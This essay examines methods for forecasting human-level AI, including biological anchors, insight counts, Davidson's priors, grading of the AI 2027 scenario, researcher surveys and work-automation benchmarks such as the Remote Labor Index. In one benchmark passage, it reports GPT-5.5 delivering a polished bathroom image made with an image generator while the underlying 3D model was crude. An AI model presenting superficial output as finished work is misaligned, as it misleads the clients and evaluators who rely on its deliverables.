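Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, is the report's best-known critic. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010. By then computers had improved enormously, but nobody had built a human-level machine.

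Yudkowsky objects that brains and machines use their resources in different ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would have predicted AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect AGI when computers match the brain's operations per second. Builders who understood intelligence better could create AGI with less computation, so no one can know how much it needs without knowing how to build it.

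Defenders of the report answer that it gives a loose upper limit. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so researchers with as much computation as evolution used should be able to produce it too. They would also need suitable training environments, and the 10^41 FLOP covers only the animals' brains. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky partly accepts this argument but still thinks the estimate is of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. If new ideas are likely to reduce the computation needed long before anyone can reach the upper limit, the limit is a bad choice for the middle of a forecast.

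There is also some evidence that comparisons with nature are informative. Cotra cites a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, which found that human technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If AI follows the same pattern, biology helps narrow the estimate, but each of these ranges spans a factor of 100, and nobody has shown that AI falls within them.

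Yudkowsky's point seems strongest for the lifetime anchor. At the growth rates above, effective computation passed Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 around 2025, but the world economy didn't start growing at 30% a year. Cotra had already raised this anchor ten-thousandfold, partly because nobody had built transformative AI at the lower level. It is reasonable to update on such evidence, but if forecasters raise the requirement whenever AI reaches it, they can't learn much from the fraction covered.

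The critics also complained that the model had too many adjustable parameters. One person changed Cotra's parameters to values he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked whether he had started with an intuition and chosen the parameters afterwards. He replied that working through the model had changed his intuition.

So far, developments since 2020 have supported Cotra's premises more than her date. Developers got most of their gains by training with more computation, as she expected, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky envisioned has replaced deep learning. But he also predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than her median, either through deep learning or through something new, and most forecasters now agree that it will arrive sooner.

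Astral Codex Ten goes further and says that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because models long ago passed tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's H is the length of experience in one training example. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now do a day's programming would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor. But developers now also train models on longer tasks, so the evidence is mixed.

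Cotra revised her forecast in 2022. Her median moved from 2052 to 2040, and her probability of transformative AI by 2050 rose from 47% to 60%, according to Epoch AI's review of timeline models. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and more confidence that scaling up deep learning would be enough.

### Counting discoveries

If Yudkowsky is right that understanding matters more than computation, it might make sense to count ideas. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and built a model in which AGI arrives once researchers have found enough of them. The model deliberately leaves out gains from spending more on computers.

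Epoch AI explains that the Median Group counted discoveries at least as important as long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural-network design from the 1990s for handling sequences such as speech. These discoveries have arrived at a roughly steady rate since 1945, and the model assumes that they will continue to. The user then has to estimate what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found, or give a range of probabilities for it.

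This makes the fraction covered an input to the estimate. Someone who thinks researchers found half the necessary ideas in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would predict another 81 years, while someone who thinks they found 90% would predict nine. The historical list can be used to calculate the speed of past progress, but not how many discoveries are still to come.

For users without an opinion, the model offers a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that the total is enormous. If k insights haven't been enough, the chance that the necessary total is greater than x is:

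$$P(\text{total} > x) = \left(\frac{k}{x}\right)^{a}$$

A smaller exponent a makes very large totals more likely. Suppose a is 0.22 and the count has grown steadily from zero in 1945. As of 2018, the chance of having enough insights would be 3% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. It would reach 50% in about 3650, when the count would be 23 times its 2018 size. These figures are close to the model's published results, which Epoch AI gives as 4%, 8% and 15% for the same years, with a median after 3000.

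Those results deserve little weight. When Epoch AI's staff were asked to divide their trust among five such models, they gave 3% to the insight count and 50% to Cotra's anchors. The assumed steady rate of discovery could be too high, because the easiest discoveries may already have been made, or too low, because many more people are now looking. The count also misses much of the progress made since. Between 2020 and 2026, effective computation grew about a millionfold, and AI went from writing unreliable paragraphs to doing research mathematics. Perhaps one or two ideas on the scale of the LSTM contributed to that, along with many improvements too small to be counted.

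### Lists of unsolved problems

Many researchers prefer to name the missing pieces. Demis Hassabis, for example, mentions continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to deal with everything on the AGI score except continual learning. Forecasters also circulate a longer list of six problems: continual learning, data efficiency, hierarchical planning, generalisation, reliability and learning from video.

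Data efficiency means learning from few examples. A child may need to see only one or two bananas to recognise another, while a standard image classifier needs hundreds or thousands of photos. Hierarchical planning means dividing a goal into smaller goals, and those into even smaller ones. For example, organising a wedding includes finding a venue, which includes phoning around for prices.

Such a list is a poor measure of the remaining distance because the result depends on which list is used. Solving continual learning, for example, would remove one of six obstacles on the longest list (17% of what remains), one of three on Hassabis's (33%) and the only serious one on Khoja and Hiscott's (nearly all).

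Weighting the problems would help only if someone knew how hard each one was, and that usually becomes clear when someone solves it. The problems are also connected, since a system that learned as efficiently as a child might need much less training for everything else. In Cotra's terms, this could lower the training requirement from the medium-horizon anchor to near the lifetime anchor, a drop of more than six orders of magnitude. Another problem on the list might prove minor and disappear as models grow.

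It can also be hard to tell when a problem is solved. The person who drew up the six-item list wrote that language models had made no progress on any of the items. That is hard to reconcile with models completing software tasks that last many hours, which they can hardly do without breaking the work into parts. But a critic can reply that planning a program is much easier than planning a year of work in an unpredictable office, and the list includes no test that would settle the disagreement.

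The list may also be incomplete. Nobody in 1990 would have listed inventing plausible references as an obstacle to human-level AI, because no program wrote well enough to do it. A machine that learned continually from its users might have a similar defect that nobody can observe yet.

The lists are still useful, even though they don't contain the C that the fraction requires. Researchers can use them to decide what to work on, and a system that fails at continual learning is clearly not at human level, however many other things it does well.

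### Seventy years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to avoid estimating the distance. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and who received only yearly reports on how much research was being done and whether AGI had arrived. He asks what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

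He starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for repeated attempts with an unknown but constant chance of success. Under this rule, after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). If every year counts as an attempt, the 64 failures up to 2020 give a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule gives the very first attempt a 50% chance of success. It would also have given the founders of AI in 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Even before seeing any results, anyone should have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast.

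His solution is to choose the first-year chance, p, to suit the project. In the version he prefers, the chance of success in the year after n failures is 1/(n + 1/p). To find the chance of success within m years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each of them, and most of the terms cancel. What is left is:

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{n + m + 1/p - 1}$$

When p = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. The table applies the formula in 2026, after 70 years without success. The last column gives the number of further years needed for the chance of success to reach 50%, which is n + 1/p − 1.

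| First-year chance (p) | Chance within the first 10 years, seen from 1956 | Chance within 10 years, seen from 2026 | Median further wait in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/50 | 16.9% | 7.8% | 119 years |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 90.9% | 12.3% | 71 years |

Davidson chose 1/300 as his central value, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, after comparing AGI with other technologies. One comparison uses 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the report, went further and objected that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson answers such complaints by saying that the trials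 are a convenient way to express long-tailed uncertainty about the total effort required and needn't describe how research works.

If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of research without AGI lower the chance of success in the next decade from 3.2% to 2.6%. The formula would give the same 2.6% if the best AI program could still play only draughts. Each further year without AGI also adds a year to the median wait, whatever researchers achieve in that year. Davidson acknowledges this limitation. He left out evidence about how close AGI is because some people don't trust their own judgement of it, and he lists avoiding claims like "x% of the way" among the strengths of his method.

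In some variants, he counts a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so many more trials fit into the years to 2036, and the central estimate for that year rises from 4% to 8% or 15%. Assuming a high chance of success on the first trial and starting the count in 2000, when computation comparable to a brain's was becoming affordable, gives up to 28%. These variants still count only inputs, so the estimate would be the same even if a thousandfold increase in training spending had produced no progress.

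He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These models give AGI almost no chance in the early decades, but their later estimates are within a factor of two of the simple formula's, because they contain no information about how many steps are already complete. He then combined the versions, giving less weight to those that had made the past failure to develop AGI look surprising and 10% weight to AGI being impossible. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

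In 2021 Davidson thought that the missing evidence made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were so far from AGI. By 2026 its absence more likely makes them too low. He meant the number as a starting point for people to update. Suppose someone starts with the 2.6% and decides that the AI of 2026 is ten times as likely if AGI comes within ten years as if it doesn't. Their estimate rises to about 21%. That increase depends entirely on the factor of ten, and to defend it they would have to judge how close today's systems are to AGI.

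### What each method assumes about intelligence

In Epoch AI's review, these three models' probabilities for 2050 range from 8% to 47%. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what separates today's systems from human-level ones. The table shows how two hypothetical developments would affect each estimate.

| Method | What human-level AI requires | Chance by 2050 | If researchers solved continual learning | If training runs became ten times larger |
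|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Enough computation, with methods not far from today's | 47% | The requirement falls by an unknown factor | One more factor of ten covered |
| Insight count | A certain number of separate discoveries | 8% | One more discovery | No change |
| Semi-informative priors | About as much effort as other ambitious technologies | 11% | No change | No change, or a few more trials |

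Davidson assumes the least about intelligence, only that people can probably build it and that it resembles other hard technical goals. His estimate is therefore difficult to refute and slow to change in response to events. The Median Group assumes that progress accumulates one idea at a time and that money can't replace ideas. Progress since 2020 has made this harder to believe.

Of the three, only Cotra's framework can convert ideas into computation. It measures an improvement in methods by how much it reduces the computation needed for a given result, so it can account for both developments in the table. But someone has to estimate those reductions in advance, and this was the estimate Cotra got most badly wrong.

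## Measuring progress against a dated forecast

Cotra's median of 2052 and Davidson's 8% chance by 2036 are hard to check before those years arrive. A forecaster who also writes down what should happen along the way gives everyone something to check sooner. The comparison produces a percentage of its own, the pace:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{progress made}}{\text{progress scheduled}}, \qquad \text{time to arrival} = \frac{\text{scheduled time}}{\text{pace}}$$

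If a forecast puts a milestone 24 months away and progress continues at 75% of the scheduled pace, the milestone arrives after 24/0.75 = 32 months. At 60%, it arrives after 40 months. The delay grows with the forecast time, so at 75% a milestone six months away arrives two months late, and one ten years away arrives more than three years late.

Many forecasts give only the final date. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without intermediate predictions, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what the years before would need to look like. It put the chance of powerful AI by that date at about 6%. Milestones can also be hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought it had clearly failed, but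 on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

### Grading AI 2027

The best-known attempt to calculate a pace concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, with former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates its programming, then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says this schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

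In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table shows the main quantities.

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
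| Length of coding task done with 80% reliability | Two versions of the schedule | 104% or 66% of the scheduled pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rising through 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Rising through 2025 | Mostly on pace |

On SWE-bench Verified, AI gained 2.5 of the 13 forecast points, or 19%. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. To combine such different results into one number, the team sorted 15 predictions into categories, scored each category and averaged the scores. This gave 58 to 66%, depending on the type of average, which the team summarised as roughly 65%.

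Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median). The team rejected this because seven of the 15 were about computing power, while most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount will achieve. That reason is sensible, but the choice matters a lot because the milestone forecast for 24 months out would arrive after 41 months at 58% and after 29 months at 84%.

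Some of the individual grades are also unreliable. The graph of task lengths that the team shared in 2025 contained an error. The same AI systems progressed at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, and at 104% when measured against a corrected central version of the forecasting model behind it.

The grade for the speed-up of research has a different problem, because the team got the starting level wrong. When the team wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its trial in which programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that the speed-up in late 2025 was at about that level.

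Suppose the schedule had the speed-up rising from 20% to 40% over the year, but later evidence indicated that it rose from zero to 20%. AI would have gained all 20 of the scheduled points, although measuring from the schedule's starting level would show no gain. The second measurement correctly reflects that AI was behind schedule, but only the first describes how fast it was moving.

### From 65% to "ahead of schedule"

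In July 2026 the team raised its figure to about 75%. The next month the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on the metrics and the type of average. Part of the rise could come from changes in what the team counted, though AI progress may well have sped up too. The team had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which AI had done badly, and had started grading public and internal speed-ups separately.

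The August grading also used a survey to measure how prominent AI was in the public mind. The survey showed no change, and this prediction was the scenario's biggest error. The team suspects it picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. Other misses aren't counted in the number. For example, the scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

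A much bigger change came in November. METR had found that Anthropic was progressing almost twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Kokotajlo and Lifland's reaction that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

Nineteen months had passed since publication, so being five months ahead would mean a pace of about 24/19, or 126%. This pace applies only to the speed-up of AI research, not to AI as a whole, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Yet this speed-up had been well behind schedule in February, and nine months later it was the reason for saying that events had moved ahead of the scenario.

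### Agreement with a scenario

A pace of 75% compares B, the present level of AI, with the level that a group of forecasters expected by now, so it doesn't mean that AI is 75% of the way to any given level. The human level, C, affects the figure only through the forecasters' guess about when AI will reach it.

A rival scenario could be identical to *AI 2027* until the end of 2026, then have AI run into problems that take until 2060 to solve. Every grading so far would have given both scenarios the same score. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. He could accept all the grades without changing his mind about the ending.

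Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may doubt that the scores have much to do with human-level ability. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up. If so, grading benchmark predictions could not settle their disagreement.

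Turning a pace into a date also requires assuming that the pace will last. In February the team calculated that a constant pace of 65% would move the scenario's final stretch, from automated programming to superintelligence, from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the team didn't expect the pace to stay constant, because it expected growth in computing power and the number of human researchers to slow. Adjusting for this moved the stretch to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

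A pace measured in 2025 also may not apply in 2027. In the scenario, 2025 is a fairly ordinary year, with unreliable assistants and better programming tools, and the extraordinary changes begin when AI takes over the research. Progress at 65% of the forecast pace in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about that later period, which might go faster, go slower or never start.

The team has since built a model with an explicit but narrower end point than human-level AI. The end point is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo thinks AI will reach this point when it makes programmers 20 times as fast. In August 2026 he estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from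 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

B is the weak point because nobody knows the present speed-up very well. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4 times, and Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study, is 1.04 times. With the same end point and doubling time, the automated coder would be 13 months away under the first estimate and 44 months away under the second.

### What makes a forecaster move the date

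Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025 his team released *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In January, news outlets reported that he had changed his mind. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April he had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November he and his colleagues all expected a stronger milestone, an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

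Only some of these changes reflected news about AI. The delay in December came largely from a changed assumption about how much AI would speed up research before it could program without people. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives as its first reason for the April change a switch to METR's newer set of tasks, which improved the measurement rather than the AI. In August the team also clarified that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, but any who hadn't could have moved to an earlier date without learning anything new.

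Forecasters also change their dates for reasons other than new progress. 80,000 Hours recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend when it came out in August 2025, yet the public considered it a flop and many experts moved their dates later. A few months after that, the mood reversed, although no one had made visible progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning. thezvi makes a similar complaint about November 2026, when many people moved their dates after METR's report. AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months, and thezvi thinks the forecasters were mostly correcting for not having believed it earlier.

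The meaning of terms like AGI also changes. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, told The Guardian that the term made sense when AI systems could only do things like play chess or Go. He thinks it no longer means the same thing now that systems are fairly general. A forecast date can move earlier because the forecaster lowered the bar for AGI, or stay the same because the forecaster raised it each time AI improved.

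### Every task and every occupation

Surveying a large group keeps a forecast from depending on one person's mood, but the result still depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would reach human level, and randomly assigned each of them one of two descriptions of that goal. One group forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other group forecast when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

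The two dates are 69 years apart, and it is hard to think of a good reason for the gap. Both descriptions were about whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether people would let them.

The occupation group had first thought about particular jobs, including one they expected machines to take over last. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a surgeon is likely to remember how much a surgeon does, while "every task" remains abstract. If this explains the gap, the later date may be the more considered one, though it may also be based too much on a single difficult job.

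The forecast date also depends on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a given number of years. The second version consistently produces later dates.

We can use such dates to calculate a fraction covered if we count time from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. By 2023, 67 years had passed. That is 74% of the total time if human-level AI arrives in 2047, and 42% if it arrives in 2116. Like the halfway announcement of the Human Genome Project, this fraction measures time elapsed, not work done.

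The forecasting website Metaculus has a much more specific question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The system has to pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and direct a robot that assembles a model car. The median forecast was about 2031 at the start of 2025. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), and in late July 2026 it was October 2032. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier tests and doesn't require a robot. Its median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028, so the harder conditions add about four years.

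The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of human-level AI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The experts' median forecast was 2050, and that of a group of superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) was 2047.

Those years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. Their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than to 50%, and it must reach 50% in a later year. Newspapers could reasonably report that forecasters expect AGI in 2032 or that experts expect it after 2050, but readers would not know that the forecasters' definition of AGI involved a model car while the experts' definition referred to the top 10% of lawyers.

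### Always the same number of years away

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away, and some past forecasts fit the pattern. In 1988, Moravec projected it for about 2010, 22 years later. Shorter forecasts have fared no better. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false.

AI Impacts has asked researchers the same questions several times, which allows a better test. If the joke were true, the predicted date would move one year later every year.

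| Survey | Every task | Wait | Every occupation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 17 years | – | – |

For tasks, the joke is clearly wrong. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the wait shrank by about a year each year, as expected when nothing surprising happens. The date then became much earlier. For occupations, the date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, which is worse than the joke implies, but by 2023 it was earlier than it had been in 2016.

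The median Metaculus forecast put human-level AI about six years away at the start of 2025, seven years away in February 2026 and six again in July, so the expected date moved back about as fast as time passed. A year and a half is too short to conclude much from this.

Mixing groups of forecasters can easily make the trend look more dramatic. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* states that expert medians moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, but its own table lists 2033 as the Metaculus figure and 2040 as the academic median.

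A shrinking wait doesn't prove that AI has covered the distance. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for every occupation came forward by 48 years. Those two releases can't represent 48 years of research. More likely, they persuaded researchers that the remaining problems were easier than they had thought. The researchers may be right, but the change in their forecast reflects a new opinion about C as much as a rise in B. From mid-2022 to December 2024, about two and a half years, the wait for every task fell by 21 years. At that rate, it would have reached zero around the end of 2026, but the same researchers' combined forecast was 2042.

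## The share of human work AI can do, and the argument that this is only automation

Researchers can collect samples of human work, give them to AI and count how many it does well enough. Unlike a date for when machines will do every task, this count shows how much they can do already. The fraction of the distance covered then looks simple to calculate, because the starting level A is zero, B is the share of human work that AI can do, and C is all human work.

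The result depends heavily on whether B counts tasks or jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs of 20 tasks each, and AI can do 95% of the tasks. If the 100 tasks it can't do are spread one per job, AI can't take over any job. If they all belong to five jobs, it can take over the other 95.

### Two samples of human work

Two tests from autumn 2025 gave very different answers. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) selected occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Most of the *GDPval* researchers work for OpenAI, which sells some of the models they tested.

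For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with freelancers instead. They posted job advertisements on Upwork and bought samples of finished work, usually with the client's brief and files. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, including an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
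|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them in the graded set | 240 projects |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation | Trained evaluators, three per project |
| What counts as success | The expert likes the AI's work at least as much as the professional's | The AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
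| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

The GDPval experts compared unlabelled pieces of work and usually spent more than an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess which piece was the machine's, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index evaluators took about 11 minutes per project and agreed 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that they judged better, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

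Both tests leave out physical labour and anything that requires talking to clients or colleagues. A score of 40% on either would therefore mean that AI can do 40% of the work that researchers found practical to test. If that work made up half of all human work, and AI could do none of the other half, it could do 20% of all work.

### Why one score was high and the other low

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The gap was wider for GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that it matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, but it completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

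Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while much of the Remote Labor Index consists of design, animation, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the AI's deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. In one case, an agent made an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. Agents often couldn't check their own work, because checking a building design or a game means looking at it and trying it out.

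The length of the projects seems to matter less. Models won less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which gives later results from the Remote Labor Index, found that the success rate didn't fall as projects got longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they fit this collection of work badly.

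The scores also depend on what counts as failure. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and the experts rated about 29% of its answers as bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If the sample was typical, GPT-5 produced something unusable on about 18% of all tasks (29% of the 61% it lost). Its score would then be about 82% if answers only had to be usable, compared with 39% if they had to match a professional's.

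Nor is 100% the human level on either test. If two equally good professionals did the same task, and judges called a share t of such contests a tie, each would win or tie with probability:

$$C = \frac{1 + t}{2}$$

An expert compared with an equally good expert would win or tie 50% of contests if there were no ties, and 60% if a fifth were ties. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was therefore close to parity with the experts, not halfway there. For the Remote Labor Index, nobody seems to have published how often a second freelancer would match the first. That number would be more useful for calculating a fraction than another model's score.

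### The scores of 2026

Scores on the Remote Labor Index soon rose from near zero. The best score was 4.2% by early 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by summer. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the scores Anthropic published on 9 November, which were 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If a second freelancer would match the first 70% of the time, human level on this test is 70%, and Fable 5.2 has covered 59% of the distance from zero to that level.

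Better models explain only part of the rise. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not far below the $200 that the median project had cost a client. Some of the work also looked better than it was. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape.

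An automated judge would have missed things like this. The Center for AI Safety built one and calibrated it on earlier models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave the model 6.3%. Readers who see a high score on this kind of test should check whether humans or software judged it.

Hinchcliffe notes that the best score has doubled about every three months, but warns against extending that trend. Two more doublings from 41.3% would give 165%, so the score has to level off, and we can't tell from the early results where it will.

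Progress on GDPval is harder to follow because OpenAI now uses an internal second version with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points on this version but doesn't give either model's score, so the gain can't be turned into a fraction of the distance covered.

Newer tests also give widely different results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular work of their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research, and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks. On GDPx, a set of long assignments in eleven well-paid fields, it got 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The best model got 12%, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of these scores by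 blocking work in biology and computer security. Within a few weeks, the same model scored 65%, 21% and 10% on three different samples of professional work.

### One undone step

Part of that spread comes from partial credit. Hong and colleagues give a model most of the marks for doing most of a job, but an employer may not be able to use the unfinished work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which models work through weeks of a company's messages, meeting notes and data. Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. It tended to do the obvious things and miss details it could have found only by combining several sources.

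Those are awkward mistakes for an employer, because somebody has to check everything to find them. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what this does to the time saved. Suppose a person tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task alone if it isn't good enough. The expected time is:

$$\text{time} = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

M is the model's working time, R is the time to review the result, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time a person needs for the whole task. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 0.39 and H was 404 minutes. The expected total time, M + R + (1 − w)H, is 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced the work 90 times as fast as a person, but using it made the person only 1.12 times as fast. If every result had been good enough and people had still reviewed them all, they would have been about 3.6 times as fast. Using the older GPT-4o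 would have slowed people down.

The part of a job that AI can't do can also be learning from experience. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Karpathy, spent over a hundred hours trying to hand parts of his production work to language models. He wrote on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that they could rewrite a transcript or pick out clips fairly well, and rated their work about five out of ten. He still hired people, because his editors improved by noticing what worked, while the models lost his preferences at the end of each session. He expected that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even though AI could do many of the separate tasks.

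In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly conclude that even a very high score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the task instructions to 42% of their original length and left it to work out the rest. Brand and Burnham still expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness.

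### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude was leading.

People outside the company can't easily check those ratings. The share can also rise without AI replacing anyone. Suppose researchers do 74 units of work a month, and Claude adds 26 units of experiments that nobody had time for before. Claude's share is then 26%, even though the researchers do as much as before. The added experiments could be very valuable, but they wouldn't show that AI could do 26% of a researcher's old job.

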